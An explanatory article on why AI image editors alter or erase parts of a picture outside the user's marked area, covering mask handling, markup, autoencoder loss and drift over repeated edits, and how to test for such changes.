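# Why AI image editors change or erase parts of a picture outside the marked area, and how to test for it

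## What counts as editing outside the marked area

AI image editors take a picture and a request in ordinary language, such as "remove the car", and return a changed picture. Many also let the user mark the area the request applies to by painting over it, circling it or drawing a box around it. The returned picture often differs from the original outside the marked area too. The differences range from colour shifts that few people would notice to the loss of whole objects.

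In an invented example, a 1024×1024-pixel photograph of a kitchen shows a vase and a cup standing apart on the counter. The user marks a 200×200-pixel area around the vase and types "make the vase blue". The editor makes the vase blue but also removes the cup. The cup had filled about 60×60 pixels, all outside the marked area, and the request did not mention it.

The program in this example is an instruction-following editor. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the task as a transformation that takes a source image and textual instructions and produces an edited image. That definition doesn't include a region, so the mark is an addition to it. The *marked area* is the part of the picture that the user has indicated for editing, here 40,000 pixels or just under 4% of the photograph. The *outside area* is the other 1,008,576 pixels.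 A *mask* is a second image of the same size that tells software, pixel by pixel, where editing is allowed. OpenAI's *Create image edit* documents a format in which the fully transparent parts of the mask indicate where to edit. Some software enforces a mask by computation, and some only supplies it to the model as a hint.

### Faint redraw, boundary spill and erasure

Suppose the user lays the new kitchen picture over the old one and compares them closely. Every object is still in place, but the wall tiles may be slightly warmer in color and the wood grain may run a little differently. Small changes like these, spread over the outside area, are a *faint redraw*. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which Qwen-Image-Edit, an openly available editor from Alibaba, added an object as requested but also altered the tone of a person's portrait.

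How faint the redraw is depends on settings such as resolution. In *ConserveEdit*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen-Image-Edit on 160 edits from MagicBrush, a collection of pictures with instructions and human-drawn masks. At 512×512 pixels, the typical error outside the mask was about a quarter of the full brightness range. At 1024×1024, the resolution at which the editor works best, it was about 8%.

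*Boundary spill* is change in a narrow band just outside the edge of the marked area, such as a blue fringe on the counter beside the vase. Researchers often exclude this band from their measurements. Jiang and colleagues allow edits to reach 8 pixels beyond a human-drawn mask, and they measure damage to the rest of the picture only outside an enlarged mask. An 8-pixel band around the square in the kitchen picture would hold 6,656 pixels, nearly twice as many as the cup.

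The missing cup is an *erasure*, the disappearance of an object or detail in the outside area. People who build tests for image editors expect erasures. The scoring instructions in *ScaleEdit-12M* (2026) give a removal edit two points out of three if "extra objects also deleted" describes the result, and *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) uses "The cup on the left is missing" as a sample description of a difference between two pictures. Both passages were written for automatic judges, so they are evidence that the failure is familiar, but not of how common it is.

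Some changes fit none of these three outcomes and need a separate description. He and colleagues also show an elephant that changed position when the editor removed something else from the scene. The elephant was not erased, and the change is too big to count as a faint redraw.

Distinguishing these outcomes matters because a cause that explains one may not explain another. An editor that regenerates every pixel slightly inexactly will alter the grain of the wood, but that alone does not explain why a cup has disappeared from the counter. A blue fringe may come from how the software handles the edge of the mask, which is nowhere near the cup.

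The tests differ too, and the kitchen example shows why. Suppose that in one result the cup has vanished and nothing else has changed, and that the bare counter differs from the cup by 100 brightness levels out of 255. Averaged over the outside area, the difference is about 0.36 levels. In another result, the cup survives but every outside pixel has shifted by 2 levels. The average difference is then 2, more than five times as high, so the picture that kept the cup scores much worse on this measure.

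Counting changed pixels reverses the order. Li and Chu (2026), in *Edit Spillover as a Probe*, count a pixel as changed if it differs by more than 15 levels after a slight blur. By that rule, the shift of 2 levels doesn't count at all, while the lost cup registers as roughly 0.36% of the outside area. Across 200 text-editing tasks, Li and Chu found average rates between 3.49% and 11.46% for five editors, so a lost cup could be missed within the ordinary variation of any of them unless someone checks for the cup specifically. *DLEBench* (2026), a test of edits to small objects, makes a similar separation. Its automatic judge first compares the general scene while ignoring particular objects, then searches the area outside the mask for local errors. The worked example in its instructions includes a yellow flower that is "completely gone".

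### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Many image editors are *diffusion models*. Their developers train them by spoiling pictures on purpose. They take a picture, add random noise like the speckle on an untuned television, and train a network to estimate the noise that they added. The mixture follows a simple rule, which Zang and colleagues write as

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

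Here $z_0$ is the clean picture as a grid of numbers, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\alpha_t$ sets the proportions. With $\alpha_t = 0.64$, the mixture is 0.8 times the picture plus 0.6 times the noise. As $\alpha_t$ falls towards zero, almost nothing of the picture remains.

To make a new picture, the software runs this process backwards, starting with a grid of pure noise. The network estimates the noise in the grid, the software removes some of it, and the two steps repeat, 20 times in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues. The broad layout tends to settle early and the fine detail late. Each step also uses the instruction, which steers the result towards a blue vase. Some newer editors, including Qwen-Image-Edit, also start from noise but estimate the direction in which the numbers should move instead of estimating the noise.

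An editor also needs the original photograph. He et al. describe how Qwen-Image-Edit and a similar editor, Step1X-Edit, use it. The network processes three sets of numbers together, which represent the instruction, the original picture and the new picture. The first two stay fixed as references, and the third starts as noise. So if the new kitchen has a cup in it, the network has made that cup afresh, using the old one as a guide.

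For speed, most of these models work on a compressed version of the picture. An *autoencoder* is a pair of networks that developers train together. The encoder compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, the *latent*, and the decoder turns a latent back into pixels. The model noises and denoises the latent, and the decoder then produces the visible picture. Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of models, shrinks each side of the picture eightfold, so the kitchen becomes a grid of 128×128 cells, the marked area covers 25×25 of them, and the cup has to fit into a patch about seven and a half cells wide. The decoder's reconstruction closely resembles the original picture but seldom matches it pixel for pixel.

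A random number generator produces the starting noise from a number called a *seed*, so the same seed gives the same starting noise. Changing the seed changes the noise and usually makes the picture somewhat different. But Hugging Face's *Reproducibility*, a guide to a popular software library for diffusion models, warns that the same seed does not guarantee the same result. Graphics processors and ordinary processors use different generators, and some calculations vary slightly with the hardware.

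Besides diffusion models, Zang and colleagues describe autoregressive models, which produce a picture piece by piece, each piece depending on those before it, and hybrids of the two. The three outcomes apply to these editors as well, because they concern the picture that comes back, not how the editor made it.

### Outside changes that the edit requires

Some edits are correct only if something outside the marked area also changes. If an edit turns a vase on a polished kitchen counter blue, its reflection should turn blue too, even if the reflection extends beyond the marked area. Removing the vase should also remove its shadow, however far it stretches. *PICABench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 editors on 900 edits involving such physical effects and found that they still had much room for improvement.

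Shadows and reflections are the most familiar cases. *BeyondMasks* (2026), a paper on removing objects from video, adds the light a lamp casts on its surroundings, the distortion of a background behind glass, and changes an object has caused by moving or touching something. The area that needs editing can also be entirely separate from the object the user specifies. *FreeDeshadow* (2026) addresses a task in which the user specifies an object and the software must remove its shadow without changing the object.

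Jiang and colleagues separate required from unwanted changes by asking what the edit would physically cause. If the edit replaces a lamp, the lamp can change and its shadow or reflection can change to a limited extent, but a face, a caption or a distant object should stay the same. They write the permitted region as $A = M \cup H$, where $M$ is the marked core and $H$ is a bounded surrounding zone for effects such as shadows and reflections. By this test, a vase that changes colour can tint the counter beside it, but the loss of a cup is unwanted because the vase's new colour could not cause it.

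The line is harder to draw where the connection lies in meaning. Li and Chu asked an editor to change the name on a shop sign from "Old Wang Noodle House" to "Xinhua Bookstore". The editor did so, and on a distant menu it also turned "Old Wang Special Noodles" into "Xinhua Special Noodles". They argue that researchers should not treat every change of this kind as an error, since it can show what a model has learned about the world. That is a good reason to study the change and a weak one to accept it. A new sign does not rewrite a menu, and the user had marked only the sign. (The bookshop also ended up with its own noodles.)

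The instructions in *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* count it as an acceptable side effect when a newly added object covers an existing one. If the request is for a large bouquet in front of the cup, the bouquet could therefore hide the cup without the cup counting as erased. This exception doesn't apply when a vase keeps its shape and only turns blue, because the edit covers nothing new.

Tests differ on which changes outside the marked area count as errors. *DLEBench* instructs its judge to count any visible discrepancy outside the masked region. This rule is easy to apply, but it would penalise a correct blue reflection. If the decision is left to the editor, it can change too little or too much when it tries to include physical effects. *Precise Object and Effect Removal with Adaptive Target-Aware Attention* (2025) reports that, in crowded scenes, its method sometimes leaves part of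 the removed object's shadow behind and sometimes removes effects that belong to nearby objects. The choice of test matters far more for shadows and reflections than for the cup, which fails both the strict rule and the causal test.

### Two questions about the missing cup

A box drawn on a picture may only show the model roughly where the change should go, even if the user assumes that the software cannot touch anything beyond it. *CannyEdit* (2025) tried three ways of giving a region to two instruction-following editors, Qwen-Image-Edit and FLUX.1 Kontext, and neither confined its edit precisely to the region with any of them. One way was to draw a red oval on the picture and instruct the model to add the object inside it. The paper used the comparison to promote a rival method, so the result deserves some caution, and it covers only two models from 2025.

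Other software guarantees that the rest of the picture stays identical, whatever the model produces, by pasting only the edited square back into the untouched photograph. If a cup were missing from that software's output, the likely cause would be a mask that covered the cup by mistake or a fault in the program. When the mark is only a hint, the model itself may have removed the cup.

Measuring how often an editor erases the cup takes many runs with different seeds, keeping the photograph, mark, instruction and model version the same. One run isn't enough, because an editor that loses the cup every time and one that loses it once in fifty runs could both return the same picture the first time. Repeating the request with the same seed mostly reuses the same starting noise, so it shows at best that this particular noise leads to a kitchen without a cup.

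## How the marked area is passed to the model

When a user paints over the vase, the software has to convert the painted patch into a form it can use with the photograph. It can enforce a mask itself, give the model a mask as a hint, give the model the image with the drawn marks, or describe the location in words. These methods can look alike on the screen, but they differ in how much they leave to the model and how well they protect the cup.

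### Masks that the software enforces

A *hard mask* is a mask that software enforces by computation. The software takes the photograph, the mask and a description of the new content. The model determines what to draw but not where, because the software keeps every pixel outside the marked area from the original. Some programs instead apply the mask inside the model while it generates the picture, which gives a weaker guarantee that the outside pixels will stay the same.

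DALL·E 2, an older OpenAI model, seems to have protected the outside area in this way. In *Mask is completely ignored in the image edit api*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user described the model as "pixel-perfect" and unable to draw outside the mask. Another quoted a warning from OpenAI that its newer GPT Image models handle masks differently. A developer who switched models could therefore send the same kind of mask and find that the area outside it was no longer protected.

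### Masks that guide the model

A *guidance mask* is a hint to the model, which may make changes outside it. With OpenAI's GPT Image models, the developer sends the photograph, a mask and a prompt, and OpenAI adds instructions to help the model use the mask. OpenAI describes this masking as "entirely prompt-based" and warns that the model may not follow the mask's exact shape. In October 2026 the newest of these models were GPT-Image-2.5 and GPT-Image-2.6, each with a Sunburst version for detailed work and a Flare version for speed.

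The model has to infer which object the marked patch refers to and how far the change should extend. Because it redraws the whole picture instead of filling in only the marked patch, it also has to reproduce everything else, and it may fail to reproduce the cup.

OpenAI illustrates the feature with a picture of a lounge, a mask, and a prompt asking for the same sunlit lounge with a flamingo in the pool. Because the prompt already gives the location, the example can't show how much the mask contributed. A user in the forum thread ran a better test on gpt-image-1, an earlier GPT Image model, with the request "Add a cartoon cat here, keep everything else the same". Only the mask indicated where "here" was, and the user reported that the cat was not placed at random. In another user's test, the model put a toy in the wrong spot and gave a person a third hand. These are single pictures from a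 model that OpenAI has since retired. They show that the mask had some effect, but not how often the model followed it.

A model can learn to rely on the mask if its training examples don't show where to edit in any other way. *MaskFlow* (2026) describes training examples with two versions of each instruction. One is complete, with the operation, position and result. The other replaces the position with a pointing word, so "make the vase beside the sink blue" might become "make this vase blue". Human annotators also reshape the masks to look like the rough patches people paint.

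Other settings in the request also affect how much of the picture changes beyond the requested edit. OpenAI's complexity setting controls how much the model plans before it draws. OpenAI warns that higher levels can introduce unwanted changes and suggests lower levels for focused edits, such as changing a sign. Sunburst and Flare both use the highest level by default.

### Marks drawn over the picture

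*Markup* is circles, arrows or scribbles that show the model where to edit. OpenAI accepts it as a separate transparent image with the same width and height as the photograph, and tells developers not to merge the two. A request cannot include both markup and a mask. OpenAI's Image API, which handles single requests, accepts markup, but OpenAI directs users of its conversational Responses API to use a mask.

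In OpenAI's example, a red circle surrounds a vase in a kitchen, and the prompt asks the model to turn the striped vase inside the circle solid cobalt blue. It also asks the model to keep the vase's shape, the dried stems and the rest of the kitchen unchanged, and to remove the red circle from the finished photo. The model has to recognise the circle as an instruction, find the object it refers to, and leave the circle out of the new picture. Only a sentence in the prompt protects the rest of the kitchen, and OpenAI advises developers to review the result before using it.

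Other editors have no separate input for markup, so the software draws the marks onto the photograph. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Scribble-Guided Image Editing* with Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, a version of Alibaba's open editor. The editor takes a picture and text, so it receives the marks as ordinary pixels in the picture.

*VibeEdit* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the picture reaches such a model by two paths. One network interprets it together with the instruction, while an encoder turns it into the latent that serves as a reference for the new picture. Ink marks on the photograph therefore create a conflict, because the model has to copy from that reference and remove part of it at the same time.

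While training their own editor, VibeEdit, built on Qwen-Image-Edit, Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of giving the marks to the encoder. When the marks were drawn on the photograph, the edits scored 58.6 out of 100 from an automatic judge. Encoding the clean photograph and the marks separately raised the score to 67.8 and reduced the typical error outside the edited region from about 6% of the full brightness range to about 4.5%. These results are a good reason to keep markup in its own file, as OpenAI does, although OpenAI does not explain what its models do with the file.

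### A description in words

The editing examples in *Nano Banana image generation*, Google's guide to its Gemini image models, use a picture and a written request. In July 2026 the guide listed four models, from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to Gemini 3 Pro Image. One example asks for a Spanish version of an infographic and adds, "Do not change any other elements of the image." The model has to work out from the description which elements to change and where they end. The instruction to leave everything else alone is also just part of the written request, so software has no marked area it can use to block changes elsewhere.

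A written description identifies a vase well enough when it is the only one in a picture of a kitchen, but with five similar vases the user has to write something like "the second from the left, behind the bowl". Zhao and colleagues wrote such instructions for 419 pictures, most of which they chose because they contained similar-looking objects, and needed about 21 words on average to specify the object and the change.

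In OpenAI's Responses API, a language model automatically revises the user's prompt before the image model uses it. OpenAI returns the revised prompt with the picture, so a developer can check whether it still includes an instruction such as "keep everything else the same."

### Rounding to 16×16 blocks

In *Gpt-image-1 problems with mask edits*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a poster who was apparently an OpenAI employee explained that gpt-image-1 treated guidance masks in blocks of 16×16 pixels. OpenAI shut this model down on October 23, 2026, and the figure may not hold for its successors, but it can be used to calculate how much damage such a grid can do.

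Suppose the marked square in the kitchen starts at pixel 100 from the left and from the top. It is 200 pixels wide, so it runs from pixel 100 to pixel 299. Blocks start at multiples of 16. The first block that the square touches starts at pixel 96, and the last one ends at pixel 303. If the model may edit every block that the square touches, the editable width is

$$303 - 96 + 1 = 208 = 13 \times 16$$

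The area grows from 40,000 to 208² = 43,264 pixels, an increase of 8.2%. The extra pixels form a strip 4 pixels wide on each side.

If the square started at pixel 105 in both directions instead, it would touch 14 blocks each way, and the editable area would be 224 pixels wide and 25.4% larger than the user intended. The editable area can extend at most 15 pixels past the square on any side. The post does not give the rounding rule. A model that edited only the blocks entirely inside the original square would change an area 176 pixels wide, which is smaller than the user marked.

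An overshoot of a few pixels could cause boundary spill, but it could not erase a cup 100 pixels away. The post offers a more likely cause, warning that a mask edit could sometimes regenerate most of the image.

### Input errors that look like model failures

Some apparent model failures start with the files the user sends. It is easy to reverse a mask by mistake, and OpenAI's own advice has been inconsistent. Its API reference states that fully transparent areas show where to edit, but a forum post told developers that transparent means keep and opaque means edit.

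The evidence favours the API reference. The user whose cartoon cat landed in the right place recommended a white mask with transparent pixels where the change should go. OpenAI's sample code for converting a black-and-white mask also fits this. It copies each pixel's brightness into the *alpha channel*, the part of an image file that stores transparency. Black pixels become transparent and therefore editable, and white pixels become opaque.

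Painting the target white and then running this code reverses the mask. This may have happened to a user who posted *Help with images.edit*. The user wanted to repaint the parts of a model F-16 and asked gpt-image-1 for a mask with the parts in white on a black background. The user's code then copied the brightness into the alpha channel. Under the rule in the API reference, this protected the parts and opened the background to editing. The user saw changes across the whole picture, "almost as if the mask input is being ignored". The thread doesn't establish whether the mask was reversed or the model edited outside the marked area.

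In the kitchen photograph, a reversed mask would protect the vase and let the model change the other 96% of the image, including the cup. Counting the transparent pixels before testing the model would reveal the mistake.

The mask file may also have no transparency. OpenAI requires an alpha channel, which a plain black-and-white file lacks. A soft brush causes a less obvious problem because it leaves partly transparent pixels around the edge, while OpenAI defines the editable area as the fully transparent part.

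A mask must have the same dimensions as the photograph. The F-16 user had requested the right size only in the prompt, which does not guarantee that the mask will have it. The maximum mask file size is 50 MB in OpenAI's guide but 4 MB in its API reference, so the smaller limit is safer to follow.

Rotation errors are harder to notice. Cameras often store a photograph sideways, with metadata that software uses to turn it upright. OpenAI requires markup to match the photograph's dimensions after this turn. A square photograph has the same dimensions before and after, so comparing sizes won't reveal markup that is rotated incorrectly. If the mark in the 1024×1024 kitchen photograph were rotated a quarter turn clockwise by mistake, it would move from the upper left to the upper right, with its horizontal position changing from pixels 100–299 to pixels 724–923. An editor that followed the mark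 correctly would then change whatever was there.

A developer can send OpenAI up to 16 images in one request, but the mask or markup applies only to the first. If the first image is a sample of blue glaze and the second is the kitchen photo to be edited, the mask or markup applies to the glaze sample.

In the Responses API, the language model may generate a new picture instead of editing the old one. If the user asks it to erase a cup from a photo of a kitchen, a new picture of a kitchen without a cup could easily be mistaken for the edited photo. The developer can prevent this by setting the "action" option to "edit".

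### How well models read drawn marks

Models often misinterpret marks that come without a written request for the particular picture. For *ScribbleEdit*, Ren, Kang and colleagues (2026) drew marks by hand on 250 pictures, 50 for each of five operations: removing, moving, flipping, enlarging and shrinking an object. They gave seven models the marked pictures and a fixed explanation of what the marks meant, but no request specific to each picture. A classifier identified the operation each model performed. A model that performed the same operation every time would score 20%. Google's original Nano Banana did best, performing the intended operation 32.9% of the time. GPT-image-1 scored 28.1%, and the other five scored between 22% and 26%.

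Nano Banana scored 100% on removal and 4% on moving, and the classifier labelled many of its other edits as removals too. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model often made random changes that the classifier mistook for removals. Misreading a mark as "remove" would delete the marked object, but it would not explain the loss of a cup elsewhere in the picture. Ren and colleagues' similarity scores cover only the edited region, so they don't measure damage to the rest of the picture.

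Zhao and colleagues tested each editor on their 419 pictures in two ways, once with marks and short notes drawn on the picture and once with a clean picture and a written instruction. All six publicly available editors scored higher with the written instruction, by 12 to 45 points out of 100. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, for example, went from 19.8 to 62.5. VibeEdit reached 79.9 with marks and notes alone, after training on 1.55 million pairs of pictures. That training used exactly this kind of input, so the result mostly shows that editors can learn to read marks.

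Three of the six editors preserved the outside area less well with marks than with words. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511's typical error there was about 15% of the brightness range with marks and 11% with words. GPT-image-1, which Zhao and colleagues tested only with marks, had an error of about 21%, compared with about 2% for VibeEdit. Some of this error may come from the marks themselves, which several editors failed to remove. FLUX.2-klein, JoyAI-Image-Edit and Step1X-Edit preserved the outside area slightly better with marks than with words, but they also scored lower on the edits themselves, and an editor that does less of what the user asked has fewer chances to damage the rest of the picture.

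Adding a short written instruction to the picture can help. Zhao and colleagues trained two models to remove objects marked with a circled scribble, one with the note "remove it" beside the mark and one without. The note raised the score from 55.4 to 81.4 and cut the typical error outside the marked area from about 4% to under 2%.

Combining marks with a full written request gives much better results. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) created VIBE, a test for edits guided by visual marks, in *How Well Do Models Follow Visual Instructions?* They found that proprietary models consistently beat open ones and that even the strongest did much worse as tasks became harder. In May 2026, Xu and colleagues compared more models on the part of VIBE that pairs scribbles with text. An automatic judge scored each edit, and the table gives averages over three runs. The "one edit" column averages the scores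 for adding, removing, replacing and moving an object.

| Model | Removing | Moving | One edit | Two edits | Three edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 5.0 | 91.9 | 81.6 | 87.8 | 84.4 | 77.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 94.1 | 74.8 | 84.8 | 80.2 | 75.5 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro | 60.6 | 36.4 | 45.3 | 35.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 61.2 | 30.4 | 63.3 | 57.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 after training by Xu and colleagues | 94.8 | 84.9 | 89.2 | 83.3 | 76.7 |

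Xu and colleagues took the Nano Banana Pro scores from the original VIBE paper and ran the other models themselves. The proprietary Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro scored below the open Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 on single edits, and extra training brought the open model level with the best, which weakens the claim that proprietary models always do better than open ones. The scores combine instruction following, preservation of the rest of the picture and visual quality, so a low score does not by itself mean that a model changed anything outside the marks.

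When a picture had several marks, models sometimes skipped an edit or applied it to the wrong mark. For example, a model could turn a cup blue when the user had circled it for a different change. Xu and colleagues first tried adding meaningless scribbles to the training pictures, which made no clear difference. They then joined several single-edit examples into one large picture, with a separate request for each mark. Including these pictures in their main training set raised the three-edit score from 52.2 to 73.3. The models apparently needed practice in matching each request to its mark.

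Even a model that interprets circles well is unlikely to treat them as exact boundaries if it was trained on loosely drawn ones. In VibeEdit's training pictures, the software drew each circle outside the object, leaving a gap of 0.25 to 0.45 times the object's equivalent radius (the radius of a disc with the same area). For a round object, the circle therefore encloses 1.56 to 2.10 times the object's area (1.25² to 1.45²). The model learns to find an object inside the circle and leave much of the space around it unchanged. If the cup stood close enough to the vase to fall inside the circle, the model would have to rely on the words of the instruction to determine that only the vase should change.

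## Why the whole picture is redrawn

Editors that receive the mark only as a hint usually use *full-frame regeneration*, producing every pixel of the output anew. According to *SpotEdit* (2025), FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit both work this way, without first separating the regions to keep from those to change.

### One edit from start to finish

Suppose the user sends the kitchen photograph to such an editor and asks for a blue vase. The encoder first compresses the photograph into a latent. A patch of 8×8 pixels holds 192 numbers, because each of its 64 pixels has three colour values. Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder reduces these to 4 numbers, and the autoencoder of FLUX.2, a newer family of models from Black Forest Labs, reduces them to 32 (Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2026, *Déjà-VAE*). The cup therefore loses some detail before the instruction has any effect.

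The software then passes the latent and the instruction to the *generator*, the network that makes the new picture. Both guide the result, but nothing in the calculation forces the new kitchen to match the old one exactly. A more detailed reference can bring it closer. In July 2025, OpenAI's forum announcement *Image generation* introduced a setting for gpt-image-1 that preserved faces, logos and fine details better. For a square picture, the setting added 4,096 tokens, the units of input the model receives. When a user asked whether masks would become stricter too, OpenAI replied that masking had not changed.

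In the 128×128 latent for the kitchen picture, the marked square covers 625 of the 16,384 cells. The other 15,759 also start as noise, and the generator calculates the cup's cells the same way as the vase's.

The decoder then adds small errors of its own. A pixel outside the marked area can change during encoding, generation or decoding, and no later step restores the original.

Developers can build editors that handle unedited areas separately. *SpotEdit* adds a check during generation that finds cells the edit doesn't need to change, then replaces them with cells from the source picture before decoding. *NEP* (2025) describes an editor that makes a picture piece by piece and, when it has a mask, generates only the pieces inside it. *RegionE* (2025) separates edited from unedited regions mainly to save computation, and works on FLUX.1 Kontext, Qwen-Image-Edit and Step1X-Edit without retraining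 them.

### What the autoencoder loses

Encoding a photograph and decoding it without an edit shows how much the autoencoder changes by itself. Libman and colleagues found a typical error of about 4% of the full brightness range for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about 1.5% for FLUX.2, though the comparison is rough because they used different photographs for each model. Jiang and colleagues found a much higher error, about 8%, outside the mask after a single edit with Qwen-Image-Edit. This suggests that the autoencoder usually causes the smaller part of the error in one edit.

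Repeating the process makes the loss much worse. Libman and colleagues sent 179 pictures through 25 rounds of encoding and decoding, saving each result with the usual 8 bits per colour value. They also tested a modified autoencoder designed to stop the loss from building up. The table shows typical errors, calculated from their average scores, as a share of the full brightness range.

| Autoencoder | After 5 rounds | After 15 rounds | After 25 rounds |
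|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.9% | 21.5% | 33.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 4.7% | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| FLUX.2 | 3.2% | 10.0% | 17.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, modified | 3.9% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| FLUX.2, modified | 1.8% | 2.2% | 2.5% |

The error of the ordinary FLUX.2 autoencoder grew about 5.5 times between rounds 5 and 25. If each round had added an unrelated random error, the total would have grown only about 2.2 times, the square root of five. The rounds therefore seem to change the picture in much the same direction, so their errors add up more than they cancel.

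The modification stops this by storing a correction in the picture itself. In each patch, Libman and colleagues reserve a few combinations of pixel values that barely vary in ordinary photographs. Call the reserved part $x_0$ and the rest of the patch $x_1$. The modified encoder $E'$ adds the reserved part, multiplied by a fixed number $c$, to the output of the ordinary encoder $E$:

$$E'(x) = c\,x_0 + E(x_1)$$

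To decode a latent $z$, the software takes $x_1$ from the ordinary decoder's picture and sets the reserved part to

$$x_0 = \frac{z - E(x_1)}{c}$$

Encoding that picture again gives $z - E(x_1) + E(x_1) = z$, which is exactly the original latent. The first reconstruction still differs from the photograph, but further rounds would not change it if the software could save it without rounding.

### Resizing and saving between edits

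Saving a picture at 8 bits rounds each colour value to one of 256 levels. In the modified FLUX.2 autoencoder, this rounding caused the slow rise from 1.8% to 2.5%. The modification amplifies rounding errors, so the test doesn't show how much ordinary autoencoders lose to rounding.

Resizing can do more damage. In *Agent Banana*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared editors on a picture of 2716×4060 pixels, or about 11 million in total. They report that editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image typically shrink their input to about 1,000 pixels a side, and that enlarging the result did not restore the fine texture. Reducing that picture to one million pixels leaves one pixel for about every eleven in the original.

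Libman and colleagues avoided resizing between turns in their ten-turn tests, so their figures for those tests exclude the loss from resizing. A user who downloads a picture, saves it as a JPEG and uploads it for another edit also adds compression loss.

### What the generator changes by itself

A *no-change control* is a run that asks for no visible change and so measures what the system alters by itself. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, used such runs to divide the change between the generator and the autoencoder. If $z$ is the latent of the picture, $G(z)$ is the generator's output and $\Phi(z)$ is that output after decoding and encoding it again, then

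$$\Phi(z) - z = \underbrace{\big(G(z) - z\big)}_{\text{generator}} + \underbrace{\big(\Phi(z) - G(z)\big)}_{\text{autoencoder}}$$

Suppose one number in the latent starts at 0.50, the generator changes it to 0.56, and decoding and re-encoding change it to 0.55. The generator added 0.06 and the autoencoder subtracted 0.01.

Wang and colleagues ran FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3 for ten rounds in two ways, once with only the autoencoder and once with only the generator, passing its latent straight into the next round. The generator caused most of the drift in broad features, such as colour and overall structure. The autoencoder had more effect on fine detail, and sometimes it kept colours steadier. The researchers concluded that the generator is the main cause of drift, contrary to the common view that repeated encoding and decoding causes it.

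In their own results, the autoencoder contributes more to the drift than that conclusion suggests. They measured drift with LPIPS, which compares two pictures by how an image-recognition network responds to them. Identical pictures score 0, and higher scores mean a greater difference. After ten no-change rounds with FLUX.2, the average score across their six picture categories was about 0.46. Skipping the autoencoder between rounds lowered it to 0.32, a substantial improvement, but most of the drift remained.

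Their Stable Diffusion 3 scores need more caution because Libman and colleagues found that the released code turned every negative decoder value black and mishandled latents passed between rounds. Correcting the code lowered the average LPIPS after ten rounds from 0.88 to 0.48.

Libman and colleagues went further by correcting each source separately. Their modified autoencoder corrects for repeated encoding and decoding. For the generator, they compare the latent before and after each turn and undo every component of the change that falls below a threshold, because they assume that a requested edit is strong and local while drift is weak and widespread. The table gives LPIPS scores for FLUX.2 [klein], a smaller and faster version of FLUX.2, after turns with instructions to change nothing.

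| Correction | 10 turns, 120 pictures | 50 turns, 197 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.730 |
| Autoencoder only | 0.35 | 0.705 |
| Generator only | 0.32 | 0.763 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.082 |

The two tests used different pictures and scoring sizes, so scores can't be compared across columns. Over ten turns, each correction helped somewhat. Over fifty, neither helped much alone, and the generator correction made the result slightly worse. That correction restores parts of the previous latent, including any errors the autoencoder has already introduced. Either source of error is apparently enough to ruin a picture over a long session, so assigning each a fixed share of the damage would be misleading.

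The generator correction weakened all six whole-picture edits that Libman and colleagues tried, such as changing day to night, because these edits spread across the picture much as drift does.

The same pattern appeared when the editors were asked to change the picture. Libman and colleagues ran five older editors for 25 rounds on 179 examples. Most of the editors alternated between an edit and its reversal. For an editor trained on MagicBrush, the average difference from the first edited picture was 0.790. Correcting the autoencoder lowered it to 0.615, and correcting the generator as well lowered it to 0.220.

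### Drift over repeated edits

In a chain of edits, each output becomes the source for the next edit. If the first edit makes the colour of some kitchen tiles slightly warmer, the second starts from that warmer colour, with no record of the original, and may make it warmer still.

Extra turns damage the picture even when the user requests no change. Libman and colleagues gave FLUX.2 [klein] ten local edits on each of 197 photographs, then repeated the test with three extra turns after every edit, each with an instruction to change nothing. Outside the boxes around all the objects involved, the average LPIPS difference from the original was 0.402 after the ten edits alone and 0.697 when the thirty extra turns were included.

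They also built PasteBench, a test in which software pastes ten objects into a scene one at a time and the editor blends each one in. The editor then removes all ten in reverse order, which should restore the original scene after 20 turns. The typical error away from the pasted objects was about 20% of the brightness range with unmodified FLUX.2 [klein] and about 6% with both corrections.

Commercial editors drift too. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen Image 2.0 and Seedream 4.0 to keep pictures unchanged for ten rounds. The average difference from the original reached 21–22% of the brightness range for Qwen and 15–21% for Seedream, depending on the kind of picture. Outsiders can't run the parts of these systems separately, so the results don't show how much of the change came from the generator. *MTEdit* (2026) found that visual drift increased over eight turns of real edits in most of the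 models it compared, including closed ones, with noticeable flaws in the sky by the last turn.

*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) shows an example of this in a four-panel comic edited with Google's Nano Banana. JPEG-like noise appeared after the first edit and grew stronger with each one. The second edit targeted only the bottom-left panel, but a girl's expression in the top-left panel also changed, since even a small change in pixels can noticeably alter a face.

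Ye and colleagues think drift also has a direction. They report that regions outside the requested edit gradually take on the textures and style the generator tends to produce, even when each new picture looks realistic. They call this *prior-induced editing drift*. In the kitchen, the grain of the wooden counter would slowly start to look like the grain the model usually produces.

Their test contains 96 sessions of three edits each, on pictures of about 11.8 million pixels. They scored the background by comparing the pictures before and after an edit, using only the pixels that had changed least. Averaged over the edits, the typical background error was about 11% of the brightness range for GPT Image 1, 4.7% for Nano Banana Pro and 3.8% for their own system, Agent Banana, which edits cropped pieces of the picture. They had to enlarge some editors' output before scoring it, so these figures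 may include errors from resizing.

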